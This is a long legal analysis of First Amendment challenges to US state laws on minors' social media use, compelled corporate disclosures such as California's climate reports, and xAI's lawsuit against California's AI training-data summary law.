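Arkansas's Acts 900 and 901 of 2025 show how hard it is to regulate a design by its effects. Act 901 would have penalized platforms for designs or algorithms that lead to addiction, drug use or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *"Unconstitutional": Federal judge blocks Arkansas social media safety law*. Judge Timothy Brooks granted a preliminary injunction on December 15, 2025. He found the Act likely overbroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

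Act 901 applied to features that companies know will cause harm, but a knowledge requirement does not stop a law from restricting too much protected speech. If a platform learns that recommending a well-known film about heroin leads a few viewers to try the drug, it has the required knowledge, but the film is still protected speech.

Act 900 had a different defect. It required platforms to "ensure" that they did not engage in practices "to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, including through notifications and recommended content, as quoted in *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (2026) by Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of such laws. This was strict liability, so a platform could break the law however careful it had been. On April 20, 2026, Judge Brooks blocked Act 900 too. He found the strict liability provisions likely void for vagueness,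 as Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026) reported. The vagueness and the strict liability made each other worse. A teenager who opens an app 50 times a day may be addicted or may just have a lot of friends, and the platform would have been liable if it guessed wrong.

The Act's limit on night-time notifications was much clearer. Platforms had to stop sending notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless parents chose otherwise, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). But the drafters had used three different definitions of a person's relationship with a platform. As a result, Judge Brooks found, the default settings and the addiction ban applied to every minor in Arkansas who visited a site, even without an account. A platform can turn off notifications for an account that lists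 a 15-year-old's birthday, but it often doesn't know how old an anonymous visitor is. Goldman suspects a botched amendment. The injunction protects only NetChoice's members.

### Why California's feeds law largely survived

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, also aims to reduce compulsive use, but it regulates particular features. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not show a minor an "addictive feed" (roughly, one personalized from the user's data). The law also sets defaults for minors' accounts, including a private mode and hidden like counts.

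In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the injunction to any rule except the one on like counts, which it treated as regulating content. The default to private mode passed intermediate scrutiny. This is the strongest support in the case for a design duty, because the judges actually assessed the rule under the First Amendment.

The feed restriction survived mostly because of how NetChoice sued. NetChoice lacked standing for its as-applied claim, and it had not shown how the restriction would work across the whole internet. The judges did reject its argument that "addictive feed" is vague (Hunton, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*). They also found the challenge to age verification premature because the state had not yet written the regulations. A platform that sues for itself, with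 evidence about its own feed, could still win.

The trial judge had already blocked the Act's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, so precise rules on notifications have failed in both California and Arkansas. Most of the rest of the Act could take effect during the litigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). After the ruling, the restrictions applied where a platform had actual knowledge that a user was a minor, according to Project DisCo's *Case Note*. The 2025 decision was still good law in March 2026, when the Ninth Circuit relied on it in the Design Code case.

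### Texas and the app stores

Texas took a different approach with SB 2420, the App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must give their apps age ratings. On December 23, 2025, nine days before the Act was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it, as National Law Review's *Federal Judge Enjoins Enforcement of Texas App Store Age Verification Law* (2025) reported. Pitman applied strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs were a student group and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that often sues alongside NetChoice.

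On June 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit stayed the injunctions, and the Act took effect. The court's order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) rests mainly on commercial speech doctrine. The majority reasoned that an app listing proposes a transaction even if the app is free, because users pay with their data. Intermediate scrutiny therefore applied at most, and the majority thought that age checks, consent and ratings reasonably fit the state's interest in protecting children. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the result.

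The order also addresses a vagueness argument similar to those that succeeded in California and Arkansas. A Texas developer is not liable for a wrong age rating if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. This safe harbor lets a company comply without predicting how any particular child will react, unlike the Design Code's data limits and Act 900's addiction ban.

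Citing *CASA*, the judges added that any injunction should protect only the plaintiffs and CCIA's identified members, whereas Pitman had barred enforcement against anyone.

On July 6, the Supreme Court refused to lift the stay, without giving reasons (Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)). At the Fifth Circuit on August 4, lawyers argued over whether an app store is more like a bookstore, which has strong First Amendment rights, or a shopping mall. Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the panel seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. CCIA (2026) expects the full case to take months or years.

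### Did the pornography ruling make the difference?

The obvious explanation for Texas's success is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 27, 2025. The case concerned another Texas law, which requires websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records. Opponents wanted strict scrutiny because the checks burden adults, who have a right to see the material. The Court instead applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The majority reasoned that a state may keep minors out because they have no right to see such material, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

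This explains only part of the difference. The reasoning in the pornography ruling, *Free Speech Coalition*, depends on speech that minors have no right to receive, whereas an app store also sells Bibles, newspapers and chess games. The Fifth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny because of commercial speech. It cited *Free Speech Coalition* for the wording of the test and for the point that a state need not solve a whole problem at once, but did not claim that the ruling covers such apps. The Ninth Circuit also read the case narrowly, noting in the Design Code appeal that the Supreme Court had considered only age checks required before a person could see certain content, and had not addressed age estimation in general.

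The timing also counts against the simple explanation. Judge Pitman blocked SB 2420 six months after the Supreme Court's ruling, and both Arkansas injunctions also came after that ruling. Texas and Arkansas both lost at the trial stage. The difference was that an appeals court then reviewed the Texas injunction and classified the law as a regulation of commerce.

Still, the ruling may have made judges more willing to accept age checks elsewhere. Mike Masnick, a critic of these laws, argued this after the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law requiring parental consent for social media users under 16 (Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*). He had warned that approval of age checks for pornography would spread to ordinary websites.

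### NetChoice's record

NetChoice has often been described as winning nearly every case, and in the trial courts it has done very well. From November 2025 to June 2026, it won at least five preliminary injunctions against state laws on minors' use of social media. This counts each law once and includes partial wins:

- Colorado's health notices, in November 2025
- Arkansas's Act 901, in December
- Virginia's one-hour default daily limit for users under 16, on February 27, 2026, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*)
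- Arkansas's Act 900, in April
- Nebraska's rules on age verification and parental consent, in June

The Nebraska judge left in place a requirement to give parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

Appeals courts have been much less favorable. Between September 2025 and October 15, 2026, NetChoice mostly lost on SB 976, got a split result on the Design Code, and lost outright in three states:

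- **Ohio:** in June 2026, the Sixth Circuit restored the parental-consent law (ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026)).
- **Florida:** on October 14, the Eleventh Circuit threw out the injunction against a ban on accounts for children under 14, which also requires parental consent at 14 and 15 (White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*).
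- **Georgia:** a day later, the same court lifted the block on an age-verification law (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*).

The Florida ruling is the most useful for drafters. The judges found the law likely content-neutral, noting that it covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with one of several addictive features. The law thus selects platforms by their design and use rather than their subject matter.

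In late August, however, an appeals court revived NetChoice's effort to block a parental-consent law in Tennessee (MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026)). None of these appeals rulings finally decided whether a law is constitutional.

Counts of wins and losses also depend on who makes them. After the Design Code ruling of March 2026, NetChoice announced that five of the six provisions it had challenged remained blocked. That count is correct for the six provisions in the appeal, but it omits NetChoice's failed challenge to the Code as a whole. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) described the same decision as the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's litigation tactics.

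## Laws that make companies report opinions and predictions

The Ninth Circuit blocked the risk reports required by California's children's design code because a company could not write one without giving its opinion on harmful content. Companies have raised the same objection to required reports on hate speech and climate change. Since 2018, courts have narrowed what counts as commercial speech and have become stricter about when a disclosure is "uncontroversial" enough for *Zauderer* review. Some of these laws now face strict scrutiny, the same test as a law dictating the text of a political pamphlet, although legislators tend to expect an easier test because a business is only describing its own business.

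### True statements on a divisive subject

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose newspaper ad told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of a service.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend that reasoning to a notice in pregnancy centers. California required certain licensed clinics, including centers run by opponents of abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortions. The notice was accurate, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and one of those services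 was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

The majority thought the notice would probably have failed intermediate scrutiny too, since California could have advertised its programs itself. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no medical license, and the majority found this requirement too burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed another 29 words, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. Because the case was about a preliminary injunction, the Court decided only that the centers were likely to win.

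Before *NIFLA*, a lawyer could read "uncontroversial" to mean that nobody disputed the facts. After it, a state could also lose because the subject was divisive, as nearly any subject can be. The Ninth Circuit has read *NIFLA* more narrowly. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it upheld a city's rule that cell phone stores tell customers that carrying a phone against the body could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges wrote that a factual statement does not become controversial just because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. In their reading, the problem in *NIFLA* was that California had made the clinics take part in a heated political dispute, against their own mission.

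Courts can also block a required statement because its facts are disputed. In 2023, the same court rejected California's cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators disagreed with the international agency that had called it a probable carcinogen.

### Reports on hate speech and misinformation

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to file reports with the attorney general twice a year. A company had to explain how its terms of service "define and address" hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). It also had to report statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category. Legislators later added a category for the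 distribution of controlled substances, according to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog.

X Corp. sued, and the trial judge refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on September 4, 2024. X Corp. could challenge the law on its face because every covered company had to answer the same questions.

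The state argued that the reports were commercial speech because a platform was only describing the rules of its own product. The judges disagreed. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the law forced a platform "to reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues", as quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank. For example, suppose a platform's rules forbid "attacks on people for who they are" and never use the word "extremism". Under AB 587 the company would still have to tell the state whether it has a policy on extremism. Listing the rule would imply that a post denouncing a religious movement may be extremist, while leaving it out would make the company appear to tolerate extremists. Terms of service are part of a company's deal with its users, but a report to the state on what the company thinks of racism is not, so Smith applied strict scrutiny.

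The court ruled against the required statistics as well as the required explanations. Counting deleted posts is factual, but counting the racist ones depends on who decides what is racist, and California had written the categories. Smith suggested that the state could have required less, such as disclosure of whether a platform moderates a category of speech, without making the platform define it.

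A brief from the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2024), also attacked the purpose of AB 587, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply whenever a state requires disclosures so that public pressure will change what a company publishes. This is too broad as a general rule, because public pressure is part of the purpose of most disclosure laws, including those on hygiene ratings and calorie counts. The argument is stronger against AB 587, because the conduct the public was supposed to influence was itself speech.

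In February 2025, California settled, agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements and to pay about $345,000 of X Corp.'s legal fees. Platforms must still publish their terms of service. X Corp. had not challenged that duty on appeal, although Goldman suggests on his blog that it also has serious constitutional defects.

### California's climate reports

California's two climate disclosure laws, both signed in October 2023, were a harder case than AB 587 because they regulate ordinary companies, not publishers of speech. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. By the court's own estimate, roughly 1,970 companies fall under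 the emissions law and nearly 2,700 under the climate-risk law, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Emissions reports follow a standard division into three "scopes". Take a supermarket chain:

- **Scope 1** is what the company emits from things it owns or controls, such as its delivery trucks and gas boilers.
- **Scope 2** is what power plants and others emit to make the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys, such as the power for its freezers.
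- **Scope 3** is everything else up and down the chain, such as methane from the cows behind its milk and exhaust from its customers' cars.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright declined to block either law and treated both as regulations of commercial speech, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The groups appealed, and on November 18 the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold for their members during the appeal, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*. The judges issued no opinion. The groups then withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

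The full ruling came on November 9, 2026, one day before the first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority.

| Required report | Kind of speech | Test | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 (SB 253) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely valid; duty in force |
| Scope 3 (SB 253), due from 2027 | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
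| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

The ruling is preliminary, and the case has returned to Wright. The Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters).

### A company's own emissions and other people's

The first dispute was over what makes speech commercial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a narrow definition tied to a particular sale, which would cover ads, labels and notices at the checkout but not a report on a company's website. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes how the state pressed for a broader view at the January 2026 hearing. The Chamber also argued in its *Opening Brief* (2025) that *Zauderer* permits only limited additions to what a company already says about a product on offer, as with the lawyer's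 ad in that case.

The majority rejected the narrow definition for Scopes 1 and 2. Nguyen reasoned that the reports contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions, so they "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). A company with high emissions may be a worse investment. In the majority's view, a company also does not have to accept blame for its emissions, judge them morally or back the state's climate policy. The majority did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the reporting duty was likely to pass the stricter intermediate test anyway.

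California needed evidence to pass that test. It cited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8%, and the majority credited them. The majority also accepted the state's interest in giving investors accurate data, but rejected its interest in preventing greenwashing for lack of proof. The state pointed to companies that lobbied against climate laws while using green branding, but the judges did not consider this inherently misleading, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

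The Scope 3 reporting requirement lost in court because it covers other people's emissions. Nguyen found these reports "insufficiently tethered" to a company's own operations and its dealings with investors to count as commercial speech. A supermarket, for example, can't directly measure the emissions from a farmer's cows. It can ask its suppliers for figures or use industry averages, but the court thought neither would be accurate enough to justify forcing the company to speak. California also had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

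The change of test affected how the majority treated the challengers' argument that the state could publish its own estimates of companies' emissions. The majority rejected this alternative for Scopes 1 and 2, but under strict scrutiny for Scope 3, it counted against the law, as did voluntary reporting.

The court's distinction between a company's own data and others' data is not sharp. Scope 2 emissions also come from another business, usually a power company. They seem to count as the supermarket's own data because it chose to buy the electricity and knows from its bills how much it used. But it also chooses its milk suppliers and knows how much milk it buys. The difference is one of degree, so a state could reasonably argue that figures slightly beyond Scope 2, such as emissions from a company's own business flights, are close enough to its operations.

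### Past facts, forecasts and judgments

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. Companies reporting Scope 1 emissions disclose how much they emitted last year, but companies reporting climate risk under SB 261 must describe what might happen to them in a warmer world and how they plan to cope. According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain matters, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make normative judgments about how climate change should affect their business models and strategy. In Nguyen's words, the law required "subjective ideological assessments", and Stempel quotes the court's description of the subject as "politically fraught".

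Defenders of such reports say that a company can describe a risk without taking a side. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* recounts an example from the oral argument, in which a company reports that the war in Ukraine threatens its supply chain without commenting on the war. A company could also report that climate change poses no material risk to it, whatever its politics. This argument is persuasive for some parts of the law. An engineer can check a supermarket's claim that a flood would close its Sacramento warehouse for a month, and the claim doesn't commit the company to any policy. The argument is less persuasive for a forecast of which climate laws California will pass, or an account of how the company ought to change.

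SB 261 bundled these items together, so the ruling does not settle whether a state could require the flood forecast alone. That requirement would be much closer to Scope 1 reporting than to the law that failed, but the forecast would still be a prediction, and a company could argue that any prediction is an opinion.

SB 261 was also unusually broad. It applied even to companies that had never spoken publicly about climate change or sold products in California, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers. Failure to report could cost a company $50,000 a year. Applying strict scrutiny, the court found that the state had less restrictive options: it could reward companies for reporting voluntarily or limit their emissions. A direct limit would usually cost companies far more than a report, but it regulates conduct, so the First Amendment does not prevent it.

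### Can the emissions law survive without Scope 3?

The appeals judges left Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be severed from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could be struck down too, even though the appeals court found that they likely satisfy the First Amendment.

As in the dispute over the design code's 90-day cure period, the hard question will probably be what legislators would have wanted. California can argue that the duties work separately, since Scope 3 reports were not due until 2027, a year after the others. The challengers can answer that Scope 3 was the law's main purpose, because it usually makes up most of a large company's emissions, and that a legislature trying to reveal the whole supply chain might not have bothered with the rest. California's argument looks better, because the staggered start shows that legislators saw some value in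 the first two scopes alone. Wright had not ruled as of WilmerHale's November 17 account.

The Scope 1 and 2 ruling is also less secure than the one on SB 261. Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the decision against AB 587, dissented in part and would have blocked both climate laws. Either side could ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, and WilmerHale put the usual deadline at about November 23.

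### Colorado's health warnings

AB 587 and SB 261 required companies to report their own opinions, whereas Colorado required social media platforms to show young users a message that the state had chosen. Judge Martínez blocked the Colorado notice in November 2025. The problem resembled the one in *NIFLA*, but here scientists also disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. Even the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory described benefits as well as risks.

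Letting platforms choose the wording may have weakened the state's case. To write the notice, a company would have had to study the research on brain development, form a view of it and publish that view under its own name. A law that requires a fixed sentence of undisputed fact, as New York's does for algorithmic prices, places a smaller burden on companies.

Laws can still require health warnings. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit upheld new federal picture warnings for cigarettes against a First Amendment challenge, finding them factual and uncontroversial even though the images were meant to disturb. No serious scientist denies that smoking causes the diseases shown on the packs. A state that wants warnings on social media would do better to start with a narrow effect supported by similarly strong evidence, if it can find one.

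### Are ordinary disclosures in danger?

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *NIFLA*, feared that the majority's approach could put much of securities and consumer protection law at constitutional risk. Justice Clarence Thomas replied for the majority that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, but he did not say how to tell which warnings and disclosures qualified.

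The climate ruling added to critics' worries. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* had urged the court to apply the standards for commercial speech to both laws, arguing that investors need the information. *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, criticizes the ruling.

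The critics can find the most examples in financial disclosure. Federal securities rules require public companies to describe the main risks to their business and the known trends that may affect their results. An oil company that does this honestly has to discuss future regulation, lawsuits and public opinion, much the same subjects that troubled the court in the SB 261 case. If including predictions is enough to make a report fully protected speech, much of what an annual report must contain is open to challenge.

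The challengers reply that annual reports accompany a transaction, the sale of securities, in which buyers need to know what they are buying. SB 261, by contrast, applied to private companies that sell no shares to the public, and it singled out one contested subject within a framework that the state prescribed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the challengers called investors' interest in the answers mere "curiosity", which they said cannot justify compelled speech.

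This reply protects the ordinary annual report fairly well, but it protects other disclosures less well. The Chamber's definition of commercial speech would also have defeated the Scope 1 and 2 reports, which are plain figures about what a company did. The Ninth Circuit's refusal to adopt that definition is the most helpful part of the case for defenders of disclosure laws. The court accepted that private companies could be required to report outside any particular sale, because the facts were about the companies themselves and mattered to investors.

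The court's reasoning on SB 261 leaves more doubt, because the report was both predictive and politically charged, and it is hard to tell which feature mattered more. Legislators can avoid requiring predictions by asking for records of what has already happened, but they have less control over the politics, since a subject may become controversial between a bill's passage and a judge's review. That could easily happen with AI. Developers who object to publishing safety frameworks, which include forecasts of severe risks, will probably cite the climate ruling. xAI is already before the Ninth Circuit over California's required summaries of training data, which the state defends as useful to consumers, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

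## California's training-data summaries

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to publish a summary of its training data. Days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, xAI sued to stop it. The summaries describe a company's own product and mostly state past facts, so AB 2013 should be easier to defend than AB 587 or the climate-risk reports. xAI has lost so far, but the judge who ruled against it thought it might still win.

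### What developers must publish

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), a developer is any person, company or government agency that builds a generative system for the public or substantially modifies one. The duty covers free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022. A developer must post the documentation again before each update that materially changes what the system does. The "high-level summary" has twelve required items:

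- on where the data came from: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and the period of collection
- on what the datasets contain: the number and types of data points, and whether the datasets include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- on how the developer used them: how they further the system's purpose, whether the developer cleaned or modified them and why, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data modeled on real samples

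Several items in the summary need little more than a yes or no. Developers may give the number of data points in "general ranges" and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. They do not have to publish the data itself or list individual works. The law exempts systems that only protect security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity.

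Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. The June 2024 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), covered all AI systems, not only generative ones. It also required sample values from the data and a description of any cleaning.

The statute has no enforcement clause. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement.

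OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries and did not sue. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework the next day. Such frameworks normally explain how a company handles severe risks rather than its training data. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls the framework, in a footnote, a "high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". The motion concedes a material risk that California would find it insufficient.

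### Compelled speech and the remark about bias

xAI asked for strict scrutiny, comparing the summaries to the reports in the AB 587 case. The company also cited *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made professional fundraisers disclose what share of donations reached the charity. That was a plain fact, so accuracy alone did not save the law. xAI added that the exemptions favor some viewpoints over others, because the developer of a security system may keep its data secret while the developer of a creative-writing model may not. This argument is weak, as Sokhansanj notes, since an exemption for a product's purpose does not obviously favor anyone's opinion.

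On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction against the state's training-data disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. A training-data summary does not offer anything for sale, but the Ninth Circuit had accepted required disclosures that inform people about "actual or potential" transactions. Bernal reasoned that the summaries do this by helping people compare AI models. He saw nothing political in someone wanting to know, for example, whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data before relying on its answers.

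xAI also tried to show that California had a political aim. Its lawyers quoted a phrase from the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that the state was trying to influence Grok's output by exposing the data behind it. Bernal gave the phrase no weight because it came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. The federation had been writing mainly about software that helps employers hire and evaluate workers. Bernal also found nothing in the statute that suggests a plan to censor models because of their training data.

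A better quotation for xAI in the same record comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which itself wrote that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". xAI's motion cites similar language from a later Senate analysis. Bernal's answer about the Labor Federation does not cover the committee's passage, but the passage probably would not change the result. The committee's sentence also mentions false outputs, privacy and copyright. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, described the purpose as helping consumers judge and compare AI systems, and none of the twelve items concerns bias.

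### Why the judge chose the harder commercial test

Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. In *Milavetz* (2010), the Court noted that it had once used *Central Hudson* for advertising that was not inherently misleading. A training-data summary resembles the lawyer's ad in *Zauderer* even less than that advertising did.

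This is the most doubtful step in the ruling. The Ninth Circuit held in the Berkeley cell phone case that *Zauderer* can apply even when a state is not trying to prevent deception, and district judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit.

The choice matters because under *Central Hudson* the state needs evidence that its law works. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but also that a fuller record might show that they have little use or that the law goes further than transparency requires. xAI therefore had "a distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood. In the climate case, California had studies showing that reporting reduced emissions. It will need similar evidence here, perhaps showing that people who read the summaries choose differently among models.

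### Taking trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognized that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI says its trade secrets are the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them, and that a competitor who knew these secrets could copy its models.

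xAI has two theories of why the law is a taking. The first is that forced publication is always a taking, as when the government seizes land, because a trade secret is worthless once its owner can no longer keep others out. The second relies on a balancing test that considers the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, the economic loss, and the character of the government's action. xAI points out that it began building models in spring 2023, months before legislators introduced the bill. Sokhansanj agrees that applying the law to older models could strengthen the claim. The timing argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, after the governor had signed the law.

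The claim failed at this stage because xAI did not identify its secrets specifically enough, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. Bernal criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). For example, xAI's motion explained why sources are valuable by describing an imaginary developer that trains on legal material from less obvious websites than its rivals use, but it did not say that xAI has such a source. The company could be more specific without giving its secrets away, because courts can keep sensitive evidence confidential. xAI itself cited an order protecting OpenAI's training data in another lawsuit.

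Even with better evidence, xAI's claim depends on how much detail California demands. If the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI would have to explain why it cannot publish one that is equally general.

### Vagueness

xAI also argues that it cannot tell how much detail the law requires. Its complaint questioned whether a developer may name "the Internet" as a source or must list particular websites, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The motion adds that a summary might have to be 100 words or 100 pages. The list of items is also open-ended, since the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had objected to that wording in 2024.

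Bernal was not persuaded, because the statute follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He thought the list was probably acceptable even though it is open-ended, since a law with no list at all can be clear enough. He left one real ambiguity for later. The statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger set.

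### The appeal

xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, appealed. Its opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime.

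The parties mainly disagree about the meaning of commercial speech. xAI would limit it to speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. It also objects to Bernal's reliance on *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about reports that drug manufacturers must file with a state agency. That agency withholds confidential trade secrets, whereas AI developers must publish their summaries themselves. Finally, xAI argues that describing how data furthers a model's "intended purpose" is similar to giving the policy opinions required by AB 587.

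California answers that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to a brief quoted by Law360. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It argues that food companies would often rather not disclose saturated fat, so a company's reluctance to disclose cannot settle the matter. xAI also writes its own summary and can add any explanation it likes. In the February hearing, xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients, while arguing that it was a trade secret. Both comparisons can be right, because a label tells shoppers what is in a food without revealing the recipe.

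Among the state's other supporters, an AI policy group, an AI safety association and several researchers warned that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and "benchmark contamination" (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). Contamination occurs when test questions get into the training data, so that a model scores better than it should. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supported a relaxed legal test for accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

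The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, issued nine days before the argument, probably helps California. The majority treated a company's reports on its own emissions as commercial speech even when they do not accompany a sale, and training data is more closely connected to a product for sale than emissions are. xAI's best comparison is with Scope 3 emissions, which a company can't measure directly. Similarly, a developer that has copied billions of web pages cannot know who owns them all. But the copyright item only requires developers to state whether their datasets include protected material, which almost any large collection of web pages does.

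### What the ruling could do to other AI laws

The appeal concerns only a preliminary injunction, so the judges could affirm solely because xAI's evidence was too weak, which would have little effect on other laws. A broader ruling could affect those laws much more.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other AI transparency laws |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial speech under *Zauderer* | Law stays in force; xAI's speech claim becomes very weak | Factual disclosures become much safer |
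| Commercial speech under *Central Hudson* | Law stays in force while the trial court gathers evidence | States must show that each disclosure works, so lawsuits become more attractive |
| Noncommercial speech under strict scrutiny | Probably blocked, at least for xAI | Public safety reports face a serious threat |
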